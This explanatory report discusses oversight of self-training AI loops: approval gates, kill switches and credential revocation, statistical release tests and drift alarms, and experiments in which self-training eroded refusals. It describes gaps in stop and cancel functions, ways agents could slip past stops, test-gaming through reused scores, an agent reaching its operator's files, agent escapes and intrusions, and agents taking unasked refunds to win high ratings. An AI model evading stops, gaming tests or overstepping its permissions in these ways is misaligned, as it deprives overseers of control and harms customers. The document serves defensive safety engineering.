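An approver needs to see the actual request. In the open-source agent OpenClaw, the confirmation window shows the command, its arguments, the folder it will run in and the agent's identity. For a release, the shop's approver should see each test case that went from pass to fail, any new permissions and the date of the last rollback rehearsal. The gateway should assemble this information from the request itself, because an agent's summary may be wrong or unduly persuasive.

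The approval should cover only what the person saw. In Zhao's worked example, the approval names an email's recipient and the hash of its attachment. If the agent swaps the file afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the gateway can block the email.

As with updates, whoever proposes an action must not approve it. This excludes the agent, its sub-agents and the person who proposed the change. Another AI model with the same blind spots should only advise. The approval record must also come from a system the agent does not control. In Zhao's example, an agent emails a document to a press address after a confirmation in its own chat window, but the company's authorisation server has no approval for it. The confirmation shows only that the interface logged a click under someone's account, which is much weaker evidence of approval than a server record.

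A request for approval should be denied if nobody answers before the deadline. OpenClaw does this, and the example settings in its *exec approvals* also have "deny" as the fallback. If unanswered requests were approved, actions would go ahead without review at night and whenever requests arrived faster than people could read them. A loop might even learn to make its requests at those times, since they would succeed more often. Refusal can cause harm when an action is urgent. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, approving each action is impossible when a decision is due sooner than a competent person could review it. The organisation must then either automate under other safeguards or not automate at all.

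Zhao suggests approving a defined batch at once, such as several named documents for one recipient, so that approvers don't face a stream of separate requests. The approver makes one careful decision, and an auditor can still check every email against it.

### When "pause" and "cancel" do not stop everything

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop functions of six widely used agent frameworks with small programs that needed no AI model. Five of the frameworks can pause for approval before an action. When one step contained both an approval request and another action, all five paused only the branch with the request and carried out the other action. The shop's agent might ask to issue a refund and, in the same step, email the customer that the money is on its way. The email would go out even if the manager then rejected the refund.

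How often this happens depends on how a model arranges its calls. When Khan ran live models on tasks written to make the problem possible, actions slipped through in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the flaw did not appear.

Cancellation had a similar gap. In all six frameworks, at least one kind of tool could still complete its action after the framework reported the run as cancelled. Khan's fix is a gate outside the framework that must allow every action before it takes effect. The gate blocked all the measured failures and added about a millisecond per write, but it works only if no action can bypass it.

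### A kill switch is several switches

"Shut it down" can mean quite different things in a self-training loop. Ending a training job does nothing about the version that is serving customers, and sending customers back to the incumbent does not stop training. The shop would need at least five stops, which it might assign like this:

| Stop | What may continue | Who may trigger it | Automatic trigger |
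|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze promotion, so that no candidate moves to the next stage | Training and the live service | Anyone who works on the loop | A log that fails verification, or a drift alarm |
| Halt training jobs | The live version | The engineer on duty | A spending cap, or a sudden jump in scores |
| Revoke credentials | Work that other systems have already accepted | Security staff on duty | Unusual tool calls, or a leaked credential |
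| Cut network access | Processes inside the sandbox | Security staff on duty | Repeated attempts to reach blocked addresses |
| Return traffic to the incumbent | The effects of the faulty version's earlier actions | The release owner or the support manager on duty | A breached canary limit |

The easier a stop is to reverse, the more people should be able to use it. Freezing promotion by mistake may delay the shop by a day, while cutting the network could interrupt payments. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares such arrangements with the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press because the danger is obvious and stopping is usually safe. Yet at a station in Massachusetts in February 2026, riders passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he later died. A company therefore needs a named person on duty who knows that stopping the system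 is their job. Restarting should require more authority than stopping.

Automatic triggers are faster than people, but many of them react only after some damage is done. Revoco's developer simulated an attacker attempting six irreversible payments, with a human reviewer who approved everything. An alarm for unusual patterns let four payments through, while a strict budget for irreversible actions, which counts them whether or not they look suspicious, let only one through.

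Revoking credentials is the most precise of the five stops and the hardest to complete. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that cancels a task, revokes its token and detects that the process has exited. But a message the agent sent earlier is still queued in another system, which then acts on it. To prevent this, the receiving system needs a fence, a rule that rejects any action based on the withdrawn authority. In the paper's tests, a scheduled action went through in three runs without a fence and was blocked in both runs that combined revocation with a fence.

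They also report three possible results of a shutdown: complete, incomplete and unknown. If a system does not answer, the result stays unknown, however long the wait. If another department has separately authorised the same worker, the worker can continue after switching to that department's authority.

Revocation has to reach sub-agents too, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that it cancel every credential derived from the original one. The same work describes NVIDIA's Sentry, a hardware design that monitors agents from outside the host computer. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that revoking a session may leave the agent's registration and its trusted links with other systems in place. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes suspended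 agents from retired ones, so a company can suspend an agent during an investigation without losing its records.

### Leases, drills and the state after a stop

Under a lease, a process may run only for a fixed period unless a controller renews its permission, so nobody has to intervene to stop it. The shop could give each training job a ten-minute lease and renew it every three minutes while the log passes verification and spending is below the cap. If the controller crashes or loses contact, the job's permission expires within ten minutes. However, a fault in the controller also stops healthy jobs. The loop must not be able to renew its own lease. Zhu and Wang point out that expiry, like revocation, does not stop work that other systems have already accepted.

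Only a drill can show whether a stop works. Revoco tests its undo procedures by performing a real action on a disposable copy, undoing it and comparing the result with the original state. This catches an undo that reports success but restores nothing, which most other checks would miss. In a similar shutdown drill, the team can start a test run with queued work and a sub-agent, trigger the stop, and use an independent log to find when the last action took effect. The team should repeat the drill after any change to the harness.

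Developers should exclude interrupted attempts from training scores. If the scorer counts an interrupted attempt as a failure, training rewards versions of the model that finish before a stop or get around it.

The organisation also has to decide in advance what a safe state is. For the shop, version 7 could answer customers and look up orders, but without permission to pay out money, while staff complete or reverse any half-finished refunds. The shop should preserve version 8's weights, logs and memory for the investigation and keep its credentials revoked. Perez examined 40 laws and other governance documents and found that none fully specified what to preserve or when operation may resume, so a company has to write these rules itself.

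### Ouroboros: a self-editing agent with an outside stop

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own harness, including its core code, and has several of these controls. Its longest public deployment, called Hope, ran for 161 days up to 6 August 2026. It exchanged messages with about 3,600 people and made 1,085 changes to its own code. People could suggest changes, but the agent chose which to pursue. Finishing one improvement could automatically schedule the next.

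Messages from all seven channels, including voice, email and Discord, enter one ordered log, so the operators can trace a change to the conversation that prompted it. For example, one change began when people noticed that the agent sometimes sent the same message twice. The paper does not mention a hash chain or a second writer, so this is not a signed log.

A panel of AI models reviews each change before it takes effect. The system fingerprints the proposed edit before and after the review and aborts if the fingerprints differ. The panel recently blocked 63.5% of attempts, which suggests the review is more than a formality. However, Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may share the agent's blind spots.

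The spending limit is outside the agent, which cannot raise it with its ordinary tools. This control is particularly useful for a loop that schedules its own next round, because it works even if nobody has diagnosed a fault. Hope had spent $110,600 on models by August.

Operators assign tasks, set the budget and choose which AI model the agent runs on through a separate channel that requires authentication. The choice of model needs protection because switching to another company's model could change what the agent refuses to do. The channel also accepts the command /panic, which a supervisor program reads before the agent does. The supervisor then ends the agent's process and every process the agent started. Under the agent's written rules, none of its code, prompts or arguments may delay the shutdown.

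The design's main strength is that it puts the stop where the agent's reasoning cannot affect it. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no episode in which the agent resisted shutdown, but they give no count of shutdowns and describe no shutdown drill, so this is only weak evidence that the stop would work. Ending processes on one computer would also not cancel a request that an outside service had already accepted. Isolation was imperfect elsewhere in the project. In some benchmark runs, the agent could access the operator's home folder and leave files on the real desktop.

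### Are kill switches feasible?

Critics object mainly to a single switch. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, a data executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argued that large organisations run thousands of linked models, agents and outside services, so turning everything off to stop one agent could do more harm than the agent. The article recommends revoking one agent's access and keeping a map of which systems depend on which. It also cites the British government, which rejected a proposed kill-switch amendment to a cybersecurity bill on the grounds that the country could not simply turn AI off. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security compared a universal switch to trying to shut down the internet globally.

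Supporters reply that a kill switch doesn't have to stop every agent. JetStream Security's "AI Kill Switch" revokes one agent's permissions while the others keep running, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*. JetStream's claim that you don't control an agent you can't stop is partly marketing, since the company sells the product. But the product does much the same thing as the targeted revocation recommended in the TechRadar article, so much of the disagreement is about what to call it.

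Critics and supporters of emergency shutdown still disagree about what to do when nobody knows which credential to revoke. Critics would map the systems beforehand, and they argue that no emergency shutdown would have prevented this year's escapes from test environments, which began with configuration and monitoring mistakes. Supporters can answer that a shutdown is meant to limit damage after prevention fails, and that a map is likely to be incomplete when an agent finds an unexpected route. In July, for example, Hugging Face stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing whose agents they were.

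Perez takes a position between the two, rejecting the idea of a single red button but calling for a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it. He had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. In the incidents involving agents, the missing element was mostly the technical means to stop them. This suggests that many organisations lack even a basic stop, though the figures depend on the models' judgements about what would have been possible.

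The EU AI Act's requirement of a safe halt for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027, as Zhao notes, because the EU adopted the proposed delay in July 2026. JetStream is therefore wrong to say that the Act "now requires" one. Companies that build a stop before that date will mostly be doing so by choice.

The supporters have the better case when an organisation runs its own self-training loop, because it controls the training cluster, the stored weights and the credentials, and so can build and rehearse every stop in the table above. The critics' objection is much stronger once other companies have built the model into their products or someone has copied its weights, because the developer may no longer be able to stop it.

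## What statistics says about release tests and drift alarms

Most of the release designs above stop an update when it fails a test or when errors rise in service. An organisation can use statistics to work out how many cases such a test needs, how often a useless update will pass by luck, and how long an alarm will take to go off. These methods come from fields such as drug safety and factory inspection, and they rely on assumptions that self-training loops often break.

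### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a candidate update fails on a fixed share *p* of requests, and a tester draws *n* requests at random. Each request passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the tester sees no failures, *p* could still be above zero. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest *p* that remains solves

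(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication use this rule for samples of more than 30 patients.

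A tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 0.1%. Passing all 500 prompts in a safety test supports only a rate below 0.6%, and a service with 10,000 requests a day could fail 60 times a day at that rate. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 4,700 trials to support 0.1%.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If only 150 of the 3,000 test requests involve refunds, finding no failures among them supports a failure rate below 2% for refunds, which is much less reassuring than the result for the full test.

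Comparing two versions takes even more data. In the earlier example, the incumbent gave one unsafe answer to 500 prompts and the candidate gave three. If the versions are equally safe and the four failures are on different prompts, each failure is equally likely to belong to either version. The candidate would then have at least three of the four failures 31% of the time (5 of 16 cases). The result is therefore only weak evidence that safety has declined, and it is no evidence that the candidate is safe. A team needs about 3,100 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the rate of unsafe answers from 0.2% to 0.6%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

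### How long a canary release has to run

Rare faults take time to appear in a canary release. If it handles 500 requests a day and a fault affects one request in a thousand, the chance of meeting the fault on the first day is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

After five days and 2,500 requests, the chance is about 92%. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends 24 to 48 hours, which would give a chance of 39% to 63% at this volume.

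Detection also depends on how many faulty answers monitoring catches. If it catches only half, the chance of detecting the fault within five days falls from 92% to about 71%. A team can compensate by sending more traffic to the canary release, running it for longer or checking each answer more closely, but more traffic also exposes more customers to the fault.

### Twenty chances to pass by luck

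A test at the 5% level accepts a useless update 5% of the time. If a loop proposes twenty useless updates and each faces an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

On average, one of the twenty passes. A loop that produces a candidate every night reaches this point in less than three weeks.

Many loops use a weaker rule and keep any update that scores higher than the current version. If ties are rare, an update that changes nothing important will score higher almost half the time. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this practice to testing many hypotheses on one dataset and reporting only those that succeed.

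### Why reusing the test makes this worse

The 64% figure applies when the candidates do not depend on the test. In a loop they usually do, because earlier scores influence what the model tries next, and later candidates increasingly fit the test's peculiarities. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, call this adaptive dependence. They distinguish it from the errors caused by picking the best of several candidates or testing over many rounds, which would occur even with new test items.

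Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the effect can be. They generated random data whose labels no model could predict better than a coin toss. A simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out test examples and 10,000 variables to choose from. The analyst kept variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into one model. The model scored over 63% on the held-out test, although its true accuracy was 50%.

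*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs only test scores. The attacker submits random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score better than half, and takes a majority vote for each item. Each list kept is slightly better than chance on the test items, and the vote combines these small advantages. The false gain grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test items. A self-training loop that keeps whatever scored well can produce a similar effect even if nobody intends to cheat.

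### Fresh items and limited feedback

The simplest way to remove the dependence is to use fresh items for every candidate, but the shop that retrains nightly might need 3,000 new labelled conversations each time. The loop can generate new items easily when a program can check the answers. However, if the model being tested writes them, the items may avoid its weaknesses.

A less demanding remedy is to limit how much information from the test reaches the training loop. If all the information it has received fits into *b* yes-or-no answers, at most 2ᵇ different candidates could come next, one for each possible sequence of answers. If the test has a probability of at most β of being misleading about any one fixed candidate, the probability that it is misleading about the actual next candidate is at most 2ᵇ · β. Dwork and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

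For a pass rate measured on *n* independent items, a standard bound puts the chance of an error of at least ε at no more than 2e^(−2nε²). With 5,000 items, the chance of an error of at least three percentage points is at most 0.025% for one fixed candidate. After the team has received ten yes-or-no answers from the test, the bound rises by a factor of 1,024, to about 25%. Requiring a margin of four points instead of three brings it back down to about 0.02%. A slightly larger margin can therefore offset a good deal of feedback, provided that the feedback is short. An exact score out of 5,000 can reveal up to about as much information as twelve yes-or-no answers.

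Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, uses this idea. It compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget *B*. It stops answering once the budget is used up. Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − β, all answers to *m* questions are within τ of the truth while the budget lasts, if the number of held-out items is at least a constant times

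(ln(*m*/β)/τ²) · min{*B*, √(*B* · ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ))}.

The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so asking many more adds little to the number of test items needed. Detected overfitting adds much more. The constants are also too large for practical use. For 100 questions, a budget of ten, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence, the formulas in the proof require about 55 million items. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment, and the algorithm still prevented the false 63%.

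Blum and Hardt's Ladder is designed for leaderboards and is simpler. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by more than a set step, and otherwise repeats the old score. Since error rates lie between 0 and 1, only a limited number of such steps can occur, which keeps the history short. With a suitable step, their theorem says that the error in the best published score is, with high probability, at most a constant times

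(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3).

On a 4,000-item test, increasing the number of submissions from 10 to 1,000 raises this bound by only about 13%, while √(*k*/*n*) becomes ten times larger. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, and it weakens when many participants share a test. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a company should count every loop and team that receives scores from the same test.

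### Stricter thresholds

Another remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each candidate. With twenty planned tests, a team can divide the 5% by twenty and test each update at the 0.25% level. The chance of any false pass is then at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent, provided the candidates do not depend on the test items. If the loop is open-ended, there is no fixed number of tests to divide by, so the team can instead give round *t* a share 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) of the 5%. These shares never add up to more than 1, however long the loop runs.

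Sun and colleagues combine such shares with limited feedback. The loop receives only the identity of the promoted candidate, if any, and the method divides the error budget across every possible history of promotions. This gives at least a 95% chance that every update promoted during the whole run is a real improvement. Small gains become harder to prove as the run goes on. With one candidate per round, 2,000 test items and versions that disagree on 10% of them, their formula gives a smallest reliably detectable gain of about 2.3 points in round 1 and about 4.4 points by round 20, after three promotions. A useful update worth one point would probably fail in both rounds.

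Teams also give an update extra chances when they check a running test every day and stop as soon as the result looks good. ZayxShawn's test accounts for this. It starts with a value of 1 and uses only cases where one version succeeds and the other fails. It multiplies the value by 1.5 if the candidate succeeded and by 0.5 if the incumbent did, and accepts the candidate if the value reaches 20. For a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, the value does not grow on average, so the chance it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so twenty useless candidates could still produce one false acceptance on average.

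*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse. This lets more good updates through and may suit small gains in ability. It suits safety less well, because even one harmful update among twenty good ones can be unacceptable. The method also tolerates losses below a chosen size, which could add up over many updates. Its guarantee assumes that reusing test items inflates scores by no more than a limit the team sets in advance, and the team may have little basis for setting it.

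### How much overfitting occurs in practice

These theorems cover the worst case, and results in ordinary research have often been much better. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting among 1,785 submissions to a real competition. They suggest that people who use a test only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are already following something close to the Ladder.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested AI research agents on eight datasets. Agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 test items, the guaranteed margin of error was 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. About 14 million feedback histories could lead to that seventh improvement, but the margin only roughly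 doubles because it depends on the logarithm of that number.

The result changed when the agents could access the validation data, which served as the reused test, and were told to maximise their score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. The danger therefore depends heavily on what data the loop can access and how strongly it optimises for the score. Pass-or-fail feedback is a sensible default because it barely reduced the agents' performance. Detailed results can go to human reviewers, but if the reviewers use them to design the next update, the information reaches the loop anyway.

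### What a drift alarm can detect

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several causes of drift: changes in the inputs, in the correct outputs and in the relation between them, as well as corrupted data. In a self-training loop, the model itself also changes.

| What changes | Example at the shop | Sensible first response |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More customers ask about returns after Christmas | Test the model on the new mix of questions |
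| Correct outputs | A faulty product means that more requests deserve a refund | Check whether refund decisions are still accurate |
| Input-output relation | The return period falls from 30 days to 14, so the same question needs a new answer | Update the help pages and retrain |
| Data quality | A software fault sends the wrong order dates | Repair the data before any more training |
| The model | A nightly update makes answers less careful | Compare versions on the same fixed questions |

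An alarm based only on the error rate cannot show whether the return policy has changed or the dates are corrupted. Retraining helps if the policy has changed, but if the dates are corrupted, the model would learn the fault.

### The CUSUM rule

A common alarm is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each day it adds the part of the error rate that is above an allowed level:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *m* − *k*).

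Here *x*ₜ is the day's observed rate, *m* is the normal rate, *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation, and *S*₀ = 0. The alarm sounds when *S*ₜ exceeds a limit *h*. The maximum keeps a run of good days from offsetting later errors.

Suppose *m* = 0.02, *k* = 0.015 and *h* = 0.05, and the observed rate rises to 0.05 and stays there. Each day adds 0.05 − 0.02 − 0.015 = 0.015 to the sum, which reaches 0.015, 0.030, 0.045 and then 0.060, so the alarm sounds on day four, when the sum first exceeds *h*.

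The allowance, *k*, determines which changes the alarm can detect. SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, says *k* is usually half the change the user wants to catch quickly, which is 0.015 for a rise from 2% to 5%. A lasting rise to 3% would stay below *m* + *k* = 3.5%, so only random variation could trigger the alarm.

The limit *h* trades speed against false alarms. SAS, another software maker, recommends judging a design by the average time to an alarm, which should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real shift. If the shop checks 50 requests a day and each has an independent 2% chance of an error, the results are roughly:

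| Limit *h* | Delay if the rate rises to 5% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 days | 13 days |
| 0.05 | 4 days | 100 days |
| 0.10 | 7 days | 4 years |

With 500 checked requests a day, the daily rate varies much less, and false alarms would be extremely rare even at *h* = 0.05. Checking more requests therefore lets the shop lower the limit and react sooner.

### Late labels and moving baselines

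The alarm sounds on day four only if the shop learns the same day which answers were wrong. In Lim and colleagues' reactor test, measurements could confirm a forecast within about ten seconds, but the shop might learn of a wrong answer about returns only when the customer complains two weeks later. The alarm would then sound on day 18. At 500 requests a day and a 5% error rate, the model would have given about 450 wrong answers by then, instead of 100. A nightly loop would also have produced fourteen more candidates.

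Late labels can also make a failing system look accurate. Few complaints about this week's answers have arrived yet, so counting every answer without a complaint as correct makes the latest days look best. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore measure accuracy only up to the latest date for which labels have arrived, and check the inputs without delay. The input checks can catch a broken data feed at once, but they cannot show whether the answers are right.

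Even when labels arrive promptly, the alarm can miss a slow decline if the baseline moves. Suppose the shop sets *m* each day to the average error rate of the previous 30 days, and the true rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a day. The average stays only 0.78 points below the current rate, well within the allowance of 1.5 points. Apart from random variation, the alarm would never sound, although the error rate would rise from 2% to about 20% within a year. With *m* fixed at 2%, the alarm would sound on day 44, at an error rate of 4.2%.

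A fixed baseline becomes outdated as products and customers change. The shop can then set a new one, but a person should first compare it with the original, as in Lonkar's bridge test.

### Assumptions that self-training loops break

The calculations above treat test cases as independent, but a model that writes its own test questions may produce many versions of the same one. If 3,000 questions come in groups of ten that always pass or fail together, they count as only 300, and a test with no failures supports a failure rate below 1% instead of below 0.1%. The bound also applies only to the kinds of requests in the sample, so a test made up of the tasks the loop generates most often reveals little about the failure rate on customers' requests.

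The scorer can also be wrong or change. If it misses half of failures, finding none in a run of 3,000 supports a true failure rate below 0.2%, not 0.1%. Gong and colleagues warn that revising an evaluator on outputs it previously selected may reinforce its blind spots. A falling error rate could then mean that the scorer has become more lenient. Regularly rescoring a fixed set of answers that people have marked can reveal this, if the organisation keeps those answers out of training.

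Sun and colleagues' guarantee requires that the test affect the loop only through promotion decisions. Training on canary conversations or on logs that contain test items breaks this condition, so the shop would need a rule like SoftModel's, which keeps test examples out of training.

These bounds apply only to a fixed version of the model. If the shop releases a new model every night and each handles 500 requests, six days without a failure are six separate tests of 500 requests, not 3,000 trials of one model. Each test supports only the claim that its version's failure rate is below 0.6%. Pooling the results would require evidence that the versions behave alike, which is itself in question. To support a rate below 0.1% from canary traffic alone, the shop would have to keep one version unchanged for six days.

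## Experiments on how self-training changes safety

Release tests and drift alarms are worthwhile only if updates can make a system less safe. Researchers have tested this by letting systems improve themselves without safeguards, then comparing their responses to harmful requests before and after. In most of these experiments, the systems refused fewer harmful requests after training, even though they had improved at their tasks.

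Shao and colleagues, who also wrote one of the deployment checklists, ran the broadest study. They tested four ways an agent can change: training its own model, adding to its memory, creating or importing tools, and revising its workflow (the sequence of steps and model calls it uses for a task). None of these requires an attacker or harmful training data.

### Self-trained weights

Absolute Zero, in which a model writes and solves its own coding tasks, is the closest of the tested systems to a full self-training loop. Shao and colleagues gave the same harmful requests to four published Absolute Zero models and to the models they were trained from. HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,000) measure the share of safe answers. RedCode-Gen measures how often a model refuses 160 requests for malicious code. AI models judged the answers.

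| Starting model | HarmBench, safe | HEx-PHI, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | RedCode-Gen, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

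All 14 scores fell. The largest change was in malicious code, where the smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests to refusing one. SALAD-Bench has about 21,000 prompts, so its drops are also far too large to be chance differences between prompts. Some of the HarmBench drops are less certain. For example, the smaller general model went from 256 safe answers to 238, and a release gate with 400 prompts could easily miss a decline of that size.

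These models were not very safe to begin with, since they answered about a third of the HarmBench requests unsafely. But a 70-billion-parameter model that had already learned to follow instructions also became less safe after training on planning tasks in generated environments.

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, a 7-billion-parameter agent that operates a computer and trains on increasingly difficult tasks chosen to suit its ability. On 140 risky tasks, the share it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For tasks involving phishing websites, it rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, while for those involving reCAPTCHA tests it fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. Part of the overall rise may reflect greater skill, because an agent that can finish more tasks can also finish more harmful ones. But skill doesn't explain all of it, because the trained agent inserted a horrific picture into a video meant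 to frighten people on social media, which it had refused to do before training.

To see how the loss develops, the researchers ran Absolute Zero on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually over the run. The training data was ordinary coding tasks with nothing openly harmful in it. To look for a cause, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the smaller coding model to imitate the correct solutions. Its HarmBench score fell to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. They suggest that the pressure to improve at the task may be a main cause. The comparison shows that the training method matters, but it cannot rule out the data as a cause because both versions learned from self-written tasks.

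A short course of safety training after self-training helped somewhat. The smaller general model's HarmBench score had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5%, and it rose to 62.75% after the model learned from 1,000 pairs of answers from a public safety dataset. That gain is 13 prompts out of 400, and the researchers did not restart self-training to see whether it would last.

### Models that had already learned to refuse

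A company would normally start a loop from a model with safety training. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, did this with three small models and two self-training methods, one of them Absolute Zero. They ran 500 steps and measured refusals on 520 harmful requests. With the other method, EVOL-RL, the results were:

| Model | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
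| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 99.04% | 69.85% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 98.65% | 75.38% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 96.22% | 72.13% |

Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps. A team that tested only at the end would not find the problem until it had run 300 more steps. In a run of 5,000 steps, the Gemma model's refusal rate fell further, to 61.24%.

Liu and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss during training. They identified internal features of the model, fewer than 2% of the total, that strongly influence whether it refuses. They then added a penalty for changing those features. Written as a quantity to maximise, the training objective becomes

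*L* = *L*(task) − λ · *L*(change in the refusal features),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the 5,000-step run, this kept refusals at 95.81%, with almost no loss of ability. A separate reward for safe answers also slowed the decline, but it reduced the gains on the main task.

The result is promising, but the paper has inconsistencies. It gives λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and it reports that an unprotected 9-billion-parameter model scored 69.85%, exactly the same as the 4-billion-parameter model, which may be a copying error. The general pattern is more credible than the exact figures because it agrees with Shao and colleagues' results. The penalty may also make a model overcautious. The researchers report only that the model refused fewer than 18% of harmless requests at the penalty strength they chose, which could still be too many for a customer-support service.

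*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed an 8-billion-parameter model through 20 rounds of self-training. In each round, one copy of the model wrote questions, a second learned to answer them, and the results were used to train the first. After each round, the researchers attacked the model with text designed to make it comply with 50 harmful requests. The average harm score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell. The experiment therefore shows further weakening in a model that was already easy to attack at the start.

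Wang and colleagues also argue that a loop cut off from human input must lose safety over time. Let π* stand for the human safety standard and θₜ for the system at round *t*. Information theory then gives

*I*(π*; θₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(π*; θₜ),

where *I* measures how much the system's state reveals about the standard. The inequality means that the loop cannot gain information about the standard without outside input. It also holds if the amount stays the same, so by itself it does not prove that safety must decline. Wang and colleagues add a more practical reason: training reinforces only what appears in the training data. A loop that practises coding may never come across a request it should refuse, so nothing in the data keeps that behaviour in place. The argument no longer applies once people test candidates against their own standard and reject the unsafe ones, because the loop is then not isolated.

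### Memory, workflow and tools

An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay fixed. This table gives Shao and colleagues' results on RedCode-Gen for two such changes, along with the effect of a simple warning added to the prompt:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a coding agent | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of a coding agent | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
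| Workflow for coding tasks | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow for coding tasks | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory results come from SE-Agent (a different system from SEAgent), running on a 480-billion-parameter model. It worked on 50 software problems for three rounds and saved general strategies from its attempts. These strategies were about fixing software, yet the model refused far fewer requests for malicious code when it had them in its prompt. The warning, which told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, restored some of the refusals without reducing the number of software problems the agent solved.

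Memory can also lead an agent to pursue good ratings. Researchers wrote 40 cases in which the stored records showed high ratings for an action that was wrong for the new request. One agent, asked only about a shop's exchange policy, issued a refund. In one run, GPT-5 chose a harmful action in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. Without the memory, no model did so in any case. Because the researchers wrote the records, the results show that a bad memory can cause harmful actions, but not how often a loop would produce one.

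In a separate simulation, the agent built up its own records over 100 rounds. Its behaviour on ten test requests was stable until about round 60 and then became much worse. Shortly before the decline, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. One rewarded mistake may therefore be enough to cause such a decline, which is a reason to test after each change to memory rather than weekly.

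The workflow experiment used AFlow, a system that searches for better ways to combine model calls. After 20 rounds of optimisation for coding accuracy, it chose a workflow that generates three answers and selects one. The selection step tended to prefer the more detailed answer, even when it was more harmful. If each answer were a refusal 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be refusals only 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time, which is close to the observed refusal rate of 5.6%. In reality the three answers would be more alike than this assumes, but picking one of several answers could account for much of the fall in refusals. A reviewer who read the new workflow would probably see nothing wrong with it.

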